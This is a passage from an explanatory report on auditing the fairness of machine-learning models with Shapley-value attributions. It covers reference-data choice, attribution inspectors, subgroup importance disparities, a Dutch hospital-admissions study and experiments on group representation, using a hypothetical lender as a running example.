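This result differs from Begley and colleagues' finding that marital status was a major source of unfairness in the same data. But they split the gap in average predictions, while Amri-Jouidel and colleagues split the gap in true positive rates, and the two studies used different models and inputs. An input can widen one gap and narrow another, so saying that marital status "causes unfairness" means little without specifying which gap was measured.

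The numbers also depend on the rule for sharing credit. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried four alternatives to Shapley's rule. One of them, the Equal Surplus value, is much quicker to compute, but it gives age a share of 0.817 instead of 0.430 and makes education's share negative. Age had a significant positive share under all five rules, and that agreement is better evidence than any single figure.

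Knowing whether an input raises or lowers each group's approval rate helps in deciding what to do about it. If an input raises the rate for both men and women, but more for men, reducing its influence narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If it raises the rate for men and lowers it for women, reducing its influence narrows the gap partly by approving more women.

### Differences that cancel

The total gap in Scenario F was near zero because two errors cancelled. Something similar happened when Begley and colleagues corrected their census model. The average predictions for men and women became nearly equal, but the contributions of marital status and several other inputs still differed between the two groups. The contributions of sex and relationship also differed, in the opposite direction, and almost perfectly offset those differences.

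Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measured this effect in medical image models. Their models convert an image into a list of internal numbers, multiply each number by a weight and add up the results to get a score. The contribution of each number is simply its value times its weight. The gap between a group's average score and the overall average, among people with the same diagnosis, is then the sum of the differences in contributions. Some are positive and some are negative, so Özbulak and colleagues define a cancellation ratio:

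C = 1 − (size of the gap in scores) / (sum of the sizes of the differences in contributions)

C is 0 if all the differences have the same sign, as in the lender's table, and 1 if they cancel completely. For the four census inputs above, the sizes of the differences add up to 1.074 and the gap is 0.482, so C would be 0.55.

Özbulak and colleagues trained 960 models to recognise malignant skin lesions in men and women, and glaucoma in Asian, Black and white patients. Some used existing training methods that penalise gaps in scores or predictions. Among the best of these, C was between 0.63 and 0.83, meaning most of the difference in contributions didn't show in the scores. When they also penalised differences in contributions, C fell to between 0.29 and 0.46. The largest gap in error rates between groups also fell by 9% to 39%, and accuracy barely changed.

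It is harder to say how much harm the cancellation does. With a long list of internal numbers, small random differences will partly cancel in any model, so some of the ratio may be noise. The numbers are also unlabelled, so a doctor can't tell whether number 200 stands for skin tone or the brand of camera. The reduction in error gaps is more persuasive, although Özbulak and colleagues picked the best settings using the test data, which tends to make a method look better than it is. The sum is exact only if the model's last step is linear.

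Averages can hide differences within a single input too. If the postcode raised the scores of half of B and lowered the other half's by the same amount, its average contribution would be zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises Lundberg's method for this and compares whole distributions of contributions instead.

### Choosing the reference data

A model can't make a prediction if some of its inputs are blank, so to calculate v(S), SHAP keeps the applicant's values for the inputs in S, fills in the rest from a set of reference records, and averages the resulting predictions. A contribution is therefore always relative to the people in those records.

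An applicant has been with the invented lender for six years. The average is eight years for all applicants and four years in B. Her history therefore raises her log-odds of default by 0.10 compared with all applicants and lowers them by 0.10 compared with B, and both figures are correct.

Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Do not explain without context*. A customer's wages help his credit score most when he is compared with all applicants, and hurt it most when he is compared with those who repaid. A customer who wants to know how to get a loan should look at the second comparison. The paper reports the same kind of reversal in a model that values footballers. A goalkeeper's reflexes raised his valuation when he was compared with all players, few of whom need such reflexes, but lowered it when he was compared with the best goalkeepers.

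The choice cancels out of the comparison between groups in a linear model, as it did for the lender, but not in a model whose inputs interact. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals firm whose model recommends only men who lift well. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. A man who lifts well scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, so the average score is 0.5.

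Revealing his sex first leaves the average at 0.5, because half of all applicants lift well, and revealing his lifting ability then adds 0.5. Revealing his lifting ability first raises the average to 0.9, because 90% of applicants are men, and revealing his sex then adds 0.1. On average over the two orders, his sex contributes 0.05 and his lifting ability 0.45. If the reference data instead contain equal numbers of the four combinations of sex and lifting ability, each input contributes 0.375.

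The model treats its two inputs identically. Sex gets so little credit in the first calculation only because the reference data contains hardly any women. This can mislead an audit for sampling skew, because the obvious choice of reference data is the training file, which may contain too few members of the group being audited. Group B makes up 9% of the lender's file but 20% of its applicants, so a random sample of recent applicants would be a better reference.

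Another option is to compare everyone with the advantaged group, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does. This tests whether the decision would be different if the model treated the candidate as a member of that group, which is closer to what people usually mean by discrimination than how the candidate differs from the average. The paper argues that with the population average as the reference, a decision could appear biased even if it used no protected information, but that can't happen with an input whose weight is zero, because its contribution is zero whatever the reference.

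SHAP explanations also depend partly on chance, because SHAP usually draws a small sample of the reference data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 100 reference records, the number in many SHAP tutorials and in the simulated scenarios above. They drew five such samples and used each to explain the same predictions from the same model. With one neural network and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs disagreed about a person's most important input 42.9% of the time. On two much smaller datasets, the most important input hardly ever changed.

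These figures concern explanations for individuals. Group averages should be steadier, but everybody in a run shares the same 100 records, so averaging over more people doesn't remove all the error. Repeating the calculation with several samples is an easy check. Summarising the reference data as a few typical records also makes the runs agree, but Hwang and colleagues found that the answers could then differ consistently from those based on the full data.

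### When inputs are correlated

Filling in the blanks from other people's records can create applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old who has been with the bank for 30 years. Researchers disagree about whether this matters.

The interventional approach allows implausible combinations of inputs. It changes one input and holds the others fixed, which shows how the model uses that input. The conditional approach fills in missing inputs only with values that are plausible given the known ones, so the credit assigned to an input includes what it indicates about the others.

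The removals firm example shows how much the answer can change. Suppose the firm's model now recommends every man and no women, ignoring how well they lift. The average score is 0.9 and a man who lifts well scores 1, so there is a difference of 0.1 to divide between the inputs.

| Approach | Contribution of being male | Contribution of lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 |

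In the conditional version, revealing that an applicant lifts well also reveals that he is a man, since none of the women lift well. Lifting therefore gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. Merrick and Taly call this misleading from a fairness perspective, because a model that selects only on sex appears to rely equally on ability.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between the interventional method, which they call "true to the model", and the conditional method, which they call "true to the data", should depend on the purpose. They trained a model on a loan dataset and replaced each applicant's most important inputs with average values. Predicted risk fell much further when they chose the inputs by the interventional method, so that method gives better advice to someone who wants to change the model's decision. In data with a simulated response to a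 cancer drug, the conditional method found more of the genes that affected the response.

The conditional approach can assign a contribution to a variable that isn't an input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that body mass index received a contribution in a mortality model that didn't include it, because it is correlated with inputs such as waist size. They suggest using this to detect a model's hidden dependence on a protected attribute, but note that simpler checks for proxies exist. Such a contribution shows that group membership is related to the scores, which the lender already knows.

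Researchers still disagree about which approach to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites one group that recommends the interventional approach for almost every use, and another that prefers the conditional one for risk management because the interventional one can give implausibly large contributions to highly correlated inputs. It also cites a count of at least four different "Shapley values" for explaining models. The interventional approach is the better choice for the lender, which wants to know how its own model produces the gap. The lender should name the approach in its report, because two auditors could otherwise get different results from the same model and both say they used Shapley values.

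Neither approach accounts for which inputs cause which. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) tried a third approach that does, using the COMPAS data. This approach gave race more credit than the version that counts only direct effects, because the paper assumed that race also influences other inputs. The paper still recommends counting only direct effects when auditing the model itself.

The usual way of splitting a gap between groups among a model's inputs can miss the effect of one input on another. In *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) split the gap between white and non-white people in a model that uses American health records to predict whether people will survive for 15 years. Poverty and use of food programmes contributed 0.0318, and sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation, contributed 0.0099. When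 they accounted for the fact that poverty can affect the blood test, poverty's contribution rose to 0.0355 and the blood test's fell to 0.0061. A health service that relied on the first split would put slightly too much weight on inflammation and too little on poverty. But the second split requires a diagram of what causes what, and they had to take theirs from earlier research because nobody knows the true one.

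## Compare how the model uses its inputs in each group

The hypothetical lender has found that postcode raises group B's average score more than group A's. Averages can hide differences, so a more thorough check is to test whether all applicants' full lists of contributions differ between the two groups.

### The Equal Treatment Inspector

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, run this test with a second model, which they call the Equal Treatment Inspector. By their definition, a model treats groups equally if nobody could work out a person's group from that person's contributions:

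S(f, X) ⊥ Z

Here S(f, X) is the list of Shapley values for the model f and the inputs X, Z is the group, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The lender would proceed as follows:

1. Split the records at random into three parts and train the lending model on one of them.
2. Calculate each input's contribution for everyone in the other two parts. Leave out the contribution of group membership, if the model uses it.
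3. Train the inspector on one of these parts to predict who belongs to B from the contributions alone.
4. Measure the inspector's AUC on the last part. An AUC of 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.
5. Test whether the AUC is further above 0.5 than chance would explain. If it is, see which contributions the inspector relied on.

None of this requires knowing who repaid, so the lender could run the test as soon as it had a model.

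The test is stricter than a comparison of scores. A person's contributions add up to their score, apart from a constant, so if the lists of contributions have the same distribution in both groups, the scores must too. But the scores can have the same distribution even when the contributions don't. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two inputs. In one group the first input averages 2 and the second averages −2, and in the other group these averages are swapped. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, but an inspector could nearly always tell the groups apart by their contributions.

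Another of their examples shows why the inspector needs to compare the whole list and not one input at a time. Each person has two inputs, each randomly 0 or 1, and the model subtracts one from the other. One group is the people whose two values match, and the other is everyone else. Each input's contribution, taken alone, looks the same in both groups, but everyone in the first group scores 0 and everyone in the second scores 1 or −1.

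An inspector that can use combinations of contributions would get this right every time. Logistic regression, which adds up the effect of each contribution separately, would have an AUC of 0.5. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression as the inspector in their main experiments, so those experiments could have missed such differences. The choice of inspector also matters in practice. For one model made of many decision trees, the AUC was 0.634 with a single decision tree as the inspector and 0.821 with logistic regression. An auditor should therefore try several inspectors before concluding that there is no difference.

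### Results on simulated and census data

Mougan and colleagues first simulated 10,000 people with three inputs, one of which was related to group membership. When the outcome depended on all three inputs, the inspector's AUC rose as that relationship grew stronger. When the outcome didn't depend on the related input, using it wouldn't improve the model's predictions, and the AUC stayed at about 0.5. A classifier that predicted the group from the raw inputs raised a false alarm in this case. The inspector also has an advantage over Ceccon and colleagues' measure of proxy strength, which counts every proxy in the data, whether or not the model uses it.

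They then used Californian census records from 2014. For a model that predicts income, they compared nine pairs of racial groups and got AUCs from 0.598 to 0.795. When they assigned people to groups at random, the AUC was 0.501. They also trained inspectors that saw only the models' predictions. These are some of the results:

| What the model predicts | Groups compared | AUC from contributions | AUC from predictions |
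|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and "other" | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income | Black and mixed | 0.603 | 0.523 |
| Having a job | Black and "other" | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| A commute of over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Living at the same address as a year ago | Asian and mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

In the last two rows, an auditor who compared only predictions would have found almost no difference between the groups.

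The inspector is less dependable for identifying which input is responsible. In the main income experiment, education stood out and hours worked mattered little. When Mougan and colleagues used linear models to compare white people with the "other" group, education had almost zero weight in the inspector, and type of employer had the largest weight. The weights aren't on a common scale, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is a reason not to rely on one run. In the same linear models, the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values changed the AUC only in the sixth decimal place.

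The method can also compare two datasets. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, tests whether the inputs' contributions to a model's predictions differ between new people and its training records. About 30% of the lender's applicants live in B's main postcodes. If the deleted customers lived in the same places as the rest of B, about 25% of the people in the training file live there. The test could detect that the file has too few people from those postcodes, but not that the missing people had repaid.

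### What a high AUC means

Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, states that if the inspector beats chance, "it proves that the model is treating groups differently". That is true by the definition above but misleading in the ordinary sense of the words. The lender's model is linear and applies the same weights to everybody, so each contribution is just the original input on a different scale. The inspector will therefore succeed whenever the model gives any weight to an input that differs between the groups.

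In B, 70% of applicants live in B's main postcodes, compared with 20% in A. If the lender picks one applicant from each group at random, there is a 56% chance that only the B applicant lives there and a 38% chance that both or neither do. Ties count as half, so the AUC for the postcode alone is 0.56 + 0.19, or 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the postcode's weight were 0.016 instead of 1.6, although the postcode would then hardly affect anyone's score. Income would also give an AUC above 0.5, because B applicants earn less on average. Most people would accept that a lender may consider income.

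So a high AUC shows that the model uses something that differs between the groups. It doesn't show how much the scores change as a result, which the lender has to get from the split of the gap, or whether the use is justified. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposes a narrower condition that deals with the question of justification more directly:

P(E | relevant inputs = x, group = A) = P(E | relevant inputs = x, group = B)

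E stands for the explanation. People with the same relevant inputs should get explanations with the same distribution, whichever group they belong to. If the lender decides that income and years with the bank are relevant, it should compare A and B applicants who match on both. Those two inputs will contribute equally to their explanations, so any remaining difference must come through the postcode. Someone must first decide which inputs are relevant, and the inspector can't make that decision.

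### Groups for whom an input matters unusually much

The inspector compares groups that the auditor has already chosen. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, instead search for the pair of an input and a subgroup in which the input's importance is most unusual. With average contributions as the measure of importance, the feature importance disparity (FID) is:

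FID = | average contribution in the subgroup − average contribution for everyone |

The average contribution of the lender's postcode input is zero across all applicants, because contributions measure differences from the average. In group B it is 1.6 × (0.7 − 0.3), so the disparity is 0.64.

Chang and colleagues borrow an example from Cynthia Dwork. Suppose a minority steers its bright students towards mathematics while the majority steers its own towards finance. A model trained on both groups could find most bright students by selecting those who study finance, but it would miss the bright students in the minority. The search could flag this, because few minority students would get the positive contribution for studying finance.

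There are too many subgroups to check one by one, so the algorithm repeatedly trains a simple classifier that uses only protected attributes to pick out people with unusually high or low contributions. After each round, it adjusts a penalty that keeps the subgroup to a chosen size, such as 5% to 10% of the data. Chang and colleagues calculated the final disparities on records that the search hadn't used. On four datasets, combinations of attributes gave a larger disparity than any single attribute in about half the cases.

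In their most striking result, age was 225 times as important in one subgroup of a census dataset as in the whole population. Its average contribution was −0.11 in the subgroup and −0.0007 in the population. Positive and negative contributions nearly cancel across a whole population, so dividing by the population average can make almost any subgroup look extraordinary. The difference between the averages, about 0.11, is more informative than the ratio.

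The COMPAS data are a more useful case. The number of previous offences mattered much more than usual in a subgroup of about 9% of the training data. The formula that defines this subgroup gives the most weight to being a Native American or African American man, although these men needn't make up most of the subgroup. The model's accuracy there was only about 1% lower than for everyone, and its false positive rate about 1% higher. But when Chang and colleagues trained a separate model for the subgroup, its false positive rate fell by 7.5% and its accuracy rose by 7%. That improvement is better evidence than the disparity in importance that the inputs predict reoffending differently in this subgroup. Chang and colleagues suggest that differences in policing could have distorted the record of previous offences, the record of reoffending, or both.

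A large disparity in feature importance doesn't guarantee a higher error rate. Chang and colleagues also measured importance with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one person. In the COMPAS data, the most unusual subgroup according to Shapley values had a false positive rate 40 points above the average. The most unusual subgroup according to LIME was a different one, with a false positive rate 7 points below the average.

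### Hospital admissions in the Netherlands

*Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* (Parsons, Girwar and colleagues, October 2026) combines several of these comparisons. Its data were Dutch family doctors' records from 2016 for 112,872 patients, 16.2% of whom had a non-Western migration background. In an earlier survey, some patients with such backgrounds had said that doctors didn't take their health concerns seriously enough. Parsons and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on the records would reflect this.

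Their main model was a logistic regression that predicted who would go into hospital in 2017. Its inputs were age, sex, household prosperity and 32 groups of diagnoses. They followed a six-step procedure of their own, Feature-Level Bias Identification and Sensemaking (FL-BIAS):

| Step | What they compared between the groups | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients' characteristics | 28.5% of non-Western patients and 8.0% of Dutch patients had low prosperity |
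| 2 | Which diagnoses occur together | Little difference |
| 3 | Direct and indirect effects of background on admission | A small effect through prosperity, no significant direct effect |
| 4 | Error rates, using several models and datasets | The main model missed 33.3% of Dutch admissions and 34.9% of non-Western ones |
| 5 | How diagnoses contribute to predictions | Cancer and unstable chronic illness contributed more among Dutch patients |
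| 6 | How diagnoses contribute to errors | Cancer contributed less to errors among non-Western patients |

The result of step 3 is fragile. Parsons and colleagues found in their own check that a weak hidden factor affecting both prosperity and admissions would be enough to remove the effect.

The gap in step 4 is only 1.6 points, which chance could easily explain. The test data contained 4,652 non-Western patients, and about 425 of them would have been admitted to hospital if their admission rate matched the rest of the group's. Their miss rate would then have a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. A version of the model that used prescriptions instead of diagnoses missed 38.4% of Dutch admissions and 40.2% of non-Western ones. A more flexible model made of decision trees missed more than 80% in both groups, so it is of little use for either.

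Parsons and colleagues also trained the main model on a balanced file with 13,592 patients from each group. It missed 32.6% of Dutch admissions and 34.4% of non-Western ones, so balancing had almost no effect on the gap. This is weak evidence against balancing in general, because the gap was already small and the balanced file had only a third as many records. But it counts against the idea that having few non-Western patients caused the misses.

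The study's abstract describes a modest bias in favour of non-Western patients. The main model was slightly more accurate for them, at 70.6% compared with 67.8% for Dutch patients, but it also missed a slightly higher share of their admissions. Parsons and colleagues say they care most about missed admissions, because these can indicate undertreatment.

### Cancer and unstable chronic illness

The contributions in step 5 partly reflect how common each diagnosis is. They come from a smaller model with only the diagnoses that place the heaviest demands on healthcare:

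| | Dutch patients | Non-Western patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a cancer diagnosis | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Average size of cancer's contribution, on the study's scale | 57.3 | 37.6 |
| Share with unstable chronic illness | 14.6% | 11.6% |
| Average size of its contribution | 148.9 | 124.6 |

Suppose a diagnosis adds 10 points to the predicted risk of everyone who has it. In a group where 6% of people have the diagnosis, it adds 0.6 points to the average predicted risk, and in a group where 3% have it, it adds 0.3. These amounts differ even though the model treats every patient with the diagnosis the same way.

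Parsons and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group. Unstable chronic illness had almost the same weight in both, 0.520 for Dutch patients and 0.515 for non-Western ones, but cancer had a much higher weight in the non-Western model. Because most patients are Dutch, a single model for everyone learns a cancer weight close to the Dutch one. It should therefore underestimate the risk for non-Western patients with cancer, and cancer should contribute more to that group's missed admissions.

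Step 6 tested this with Cohort Shapley, which divides up an error instead of a prediction. The error can be a missed admission or the difference between the outcome and the predicted risk. The method compares each patient only with real patients who share some of the same characteristics, so it avoids impossible combinations of inputs. Contrary to expectation, cancer contributed less to errors among non-Western patients than among Dutch ones. Unstable chronic illness contributed a lot to missed admissions.

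Parsons and colleagues suggest that non-Western patients may attend cancer screening less often, so that doctors find their cancers later, when a hospital stay is more likely. This would explain the higher weight but not the smaller contribution to errors. They attribute the smaller contribution partly to the rarity of cancer diagnoses in the group, and add that the patients who went into hospital may have had different combinations of illnesses.

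Unrecorded disease could produce both results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group has 100 people with cancer. Half have a mild form that puts 20% of them in hospital, and half have a serious form that puts 60% there. If doctors diagnose everyone, 40% of the recorded cancer patients go into hospital. If they overlook half of the mild cases, 35 of the 75 recorded patients do, or 47%. A model trained on this group would give cancer more weight, although the disease is no more dangerous. Five of the 25 undiagnosed people also go into hospital. The model would probably fail to predict those admissions, and little of the error would be attributed to cancer because it isn't in these patients' records. The study's data can't show whether anything like this happened, but Parsons and colleagues warn that, for unstable chronic illness, a missing diagnosis can mean either no disease or no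 record of it.

The most serious weakness is the model's low precision. It was about 18%, so of every 100 patients the model flagged, about 82 did not go into hospital. Judging by its error rates, the model flagged about 35% of all patients, and their risk was a little under twice the average. Parsons and colleagues accept that this makes the error rates and contributions less reliable, and they describe the differences between groups as signals for generating hypotheses. They argue that comparisons between groups remain useful even when the model is weak. This is less convincing because there were five times as many Dutch patients as in the other group, so the noise is unlikely to affect both groups equally.

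They list other limits too. The non-Western group combines people from ten countries and includes both migrants and children of migrants. The measure of prosperity leaves out education. If some patients have trouble getting care, hospital admissions are a poor measure of how ill they are.

An input can contribute more to predictions for one group even when the model applies the same rule to everyone. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Predicting Early Onset Hypertension in the US* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used race as an input to predict high blood pressure in American adults aged 55 or under. It found that being African American mattered more to predictions for African Americans than for other people. Much of this difference could arise because only about 13% of the study's population were African American. In a linear model, a yes-or-no input with weight w would contribute 0.87w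 for them and −0.13w for everyone else, so its contribution would be nearly seven times as large for African Americans. The study's model isn't linear, so these figures are only a guide. The study also found that cholesterol mattered more among people over 40, which could have a similar explanation if high cholesterol is more common at that age. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing people who have the same value of the input, such as younger and older people who all have high cholesterol.

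### How far to trust an explanation

Even an accurate attribution describes what the model learned, which may be wrong about the world, as with the lender's postcodes. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) accepts that explanations can in principle help uncover direct discrimination, but says they can't address some other aspects of fairness, including how the data was sourced. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* goes further and argues that explaining a finished model from the outside can never certify that its reasoning is fair without assumptions about what causes what.

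Explanations can also be less accurate for one group than for another. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied explanations that use a simpler model to imitate a complicated one. It measured fidelity, which is how closely the imitation matches the original, in data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between subgroups, and in the worst case, fidelity for a disadvantaged group was 21% below the average.

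They also prove a simple result about what this does to an audit. Write the imitation's prediction as the model's prediction plus an error. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives:

gap in the imitation = gap in the model + (average error in B − average error in A)

The lender's model would refuse 35% of B and 15% of A. If an imitation of it refuses 25% of B and 15% of A, it shows a gap of 10 points instead of 20. Because B is a fifth of all applicants, the imitation's overall refusal rate is only 2 points too low, and a check of the average would probably not raise concern. Balagopalan and colleagues narrowed such differences in fidelity between groups by balancing or reweighting the groups when training the imitation, but could not remove them. Exact Shapley values avoid this problem because they add up to the model's own score, so measuring fidelity in each group matters more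 when an auditor uses LIME or a similar method.

These comparisons are reliable only if the explanations are accurate. An organisation under audit can shape the explanations it provides, so the auditor should choose the data used to test the model.

### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

Many researchers hope that explanations will let loan officers, doctors or applicants judge for themselves whether a model is fair. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims about explanations and fairness into seven types. It found the literature highly optimistic, but often vague about which kind of fairness explanations would bring about, or how.

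Two of the seven claims are easy to confuse: that explanations help people judge whether a system is fair, and that explanations make people see it as fairer. If the lender's refused applicants felt better treated after reading an explanation, the second claim would be true, even though they still had no loan. Deck and colleagues point out that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Comparing error rates can reveal a gap without any explanation, and people can understand a model perfectly and still consider it unfair.

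Experiments on trust are a further reason for doubt. Balagopalan and colleagues cite one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which seeing explanations from a bad model made people more likely to trust it, even when it was clearly wrong. In another, by Buçinca and others, people wrongly trusted the explanations they found most useful. This evidence is indirect, because neither experiment asked people to look for unfairness between groups. Still, if explanations make people more inclined to accept wrong predictions, those people probably can't be relied on to catch unfair ones.

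The lender's loan officers would miss the pattern because they see one applicant at a time. For anyone in B's main postcodes, whether they belong to A or B, the explanation shows that the postcode added 1.12 to the log-odds of default, and nothing in it looks wrong. The pattern appears only when someone with access to the group records compares thousands of explanations, so the lender can't leave this check to loan officers.

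## Find out whether the sample is the cause

The hypothetical lender knows that its model scores group B too high and that most of the excess comes through the postcode. It doesn't yet know why the records from those postcodes contain so many defaults. It needs to find out before choosing a remedy, because a remedy that works for one cause can be useless or harmful for another.

### One gap, several causes

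Missing repayers, wrong labels or a real difference between the groups could explain the 25% default rate in B's records. Two other causes could produce a gap in errors between the groups. The file might hold too few B records for the model to learn what makes a B applicant reliable. Collecting more would help in that case, but if repayers were missing, more records from the same bank would repeat the fault. Or the inputs might predict repayment less well for B, perhaps because B customers have shorter credit histories, and only a better input would fix that.

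The lender still can't tell from the file alone whether the sample is the cause, because two analysts could always draw opposing causal diagrams that fit the file equally well, as Jones and Glocker point out. The lender therefore needs something new, such as a changed training set, a rechecked label or outcomes from outside the file.

### Does a group's share of the data matter?

Early experiments suggested that an unbalanced sample can make a model less accurate for the under-represented group. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of models trained to recognise 14 chest diseases from X-rays of men only, women only or a mixture. The models did worse on the sex that was missing from training. Even when a quarter of the training images came from one sex, average performance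 on that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. Models trained on an even split did about as well on men as models trained only on men, and about as well on women as models trained only on women.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, varied the mix in five datasets while keeping the size of the training set fixed. A group's error could change considerably with its share. Error over the whole population rose sharply only near the extremes, and only in the two image datasets. In skin images, for example, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than a fifth of the training set. They summarised the pattern in a formula:

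error in group g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the total number of records. The first term shrinks as records from the group are added, the second shrinks as records from anyone are added, and δ is the error that remains however much data is collected. Rolf and colleagues warn that the fitted values are unstable. They used pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to recommend a mix of two genres for a new set of 40,000 reviews. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

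Ceccon and colleagues tested eight combinations of dataset and characteristic, with ten training runs for each setting. In some runs they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they kept the group but changed 20% of its positive labels, such as "high income" or "disease present", to negative. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the two groups on unaltered test data.

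| Prediction and characteristic | Undamaged data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult data), sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Income (Adult data), marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Violent crime by community, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Credit risk, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
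| Chest disease, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Skin condition, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Removing the group caused a statistically significant increase in the gap in only two rows, sex in the income data and sex in the chest X-rays. For marital status, the gap shrank. Even for sex in the income data, removing 80% of the women left the gap at 0.09, and it jumped only when no women remained. Flipping a fifth of the positive labels widened the gap significantly in four rows. Some of the other rows are too noisy to show much. In the credit data, for instance, the gap on undamaged data typically varied by 0.13 between runs, so an increase of several points could easily have gone unnoticed.

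When a fifth of the positive labels were flipped, six of the eight rows showed a smaller gap with the group left out than with it kept in. The difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for marital status, so this is a reason to check labels before adding records, but it doesn't justify leaving people out.

### Why some groups depend on their share

Alloula and colleagues' latent separation hypothesis is that a group's share of the training data matters when the model's internal representation separates that group from others. The model then has to learn about the group from the group's own examples.

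To measure how much a group's share of the training data affects accuracy on that group, they fitted a straight line to accuracy across their eleven mixes for each characteristic. The slopes ran from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy on a group rises by 14 percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%. When they retrained whole models, the slope was 0.129 for the source of skin images, 0.094 for whether an online comment mentioned sexual orientation, and 0.004 for sex in chest X-rays.

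Their theorem measures separation by total variation distance. Take everyone with the same outcome and pick any region of the model's internal representation. If 30% of one group and 22% of the other fall in that region, the distance is at least 0.08. The distance is the largest such difference over all possible regions. If it is at most ε for both outcomes, then:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

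If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by one point, a new group mix can't change either group's accuracy by more than seven points. The theorem assumes that the representation stays fixed and only the model's last step is retrained, the two training sets differ only in their group mix, and the test population stays the same.

If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, the groups also need equal base rates. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the outcome occurs in 90% of the first and 10% of the second. Replacing a model that always predicts the outcome with one that never does leaves overall accuracy at 50%, but the first group's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, even if ε is zero. The experiments avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

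The bound is also loose. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the distance between high and low digits was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 points. The distance between red and green digits was about half that, which would allow about 17 points, yet colour hardly mattered. Better evidence for the hypothesis is that separation and slopes rose together across the datasets, including when Alloula and colleagues retrained whole models or trained them from scratch. When they forced one model to separate its groups less, its slope fell from 0.01 to 0, which is too small a change to prove much.

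A hospital could use this to decide what data to collect. In two large X-ray models, balancing the training images by equipment or camera position raised accuracy on subgroups by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

### What these experiments left out

The older and newer results conflict less than they appear to. Larrazabal and colleagues compared models trained without any X-rays of one sex, while Alloula and colleagues mostly started with models already trained on both. Ceccon and colleagues used one of the same X-ray collections as Larrazabal and colleagues and also found a wider gap when the training data included no women. The studies suggest that a group's share of the training data matters for some groups and some tasks, and most of all when the group is nearly absent.

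The experiments by Ceccon and colleagues did not test the lender's fault, and neither did the other studies. Rolf and colleagues drew records at random within each group, and Larrazabal and colleagues gave their male and female training sets equal numbers of cases of each disease. The balanced file of Dutch patients also changed only how many people came from each group. These studies are evidence about under-representation, and they give no reason to think that differential sampling bias is harmless.

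The label-flipping experiments come closer. The careless clerk imagined earlier would have had to mislabel one in six of B's repayers to produce the 25% default rate. Ceccon and colleagues flipped slightly more, one in five, and found the largest increases where the inputs revealed the group well. Jones and Glocker mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases, and accuracy fell significantly only where a second model could identify the group with an AUC above 0.9.

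### Change the group's share and plot its error

The lender can run the same kind of experiment on its own data. It builds training sets of 800 records each, varying B's share from 0% to 100%, and trains several models on each set. It then tests all the models on the new applicants it approved regardless of what the model predicted.

If scarcity is the problem, B's error should fall as B's share of the training data rises, but the fault in the lender's data makes the error grow. Suppose the inputs predict default in the same way in both groups and the model can't tell the groups apart. When trained on A alone, the model predicts an average risk of 10% for B, which is correct. The prediction rises to 17.5% when half of the records come from B and to 25% when they all do. When a group's error grows as its records are added, the records are probably faulty, although wrong labels would produce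 the same curve.

Because the total is fixed, every extra B record replaces one from A. A learning curve avoids this by increasing the total and keeping the mix the same. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, fit one for each group:

error in group a = α / n^β + δ

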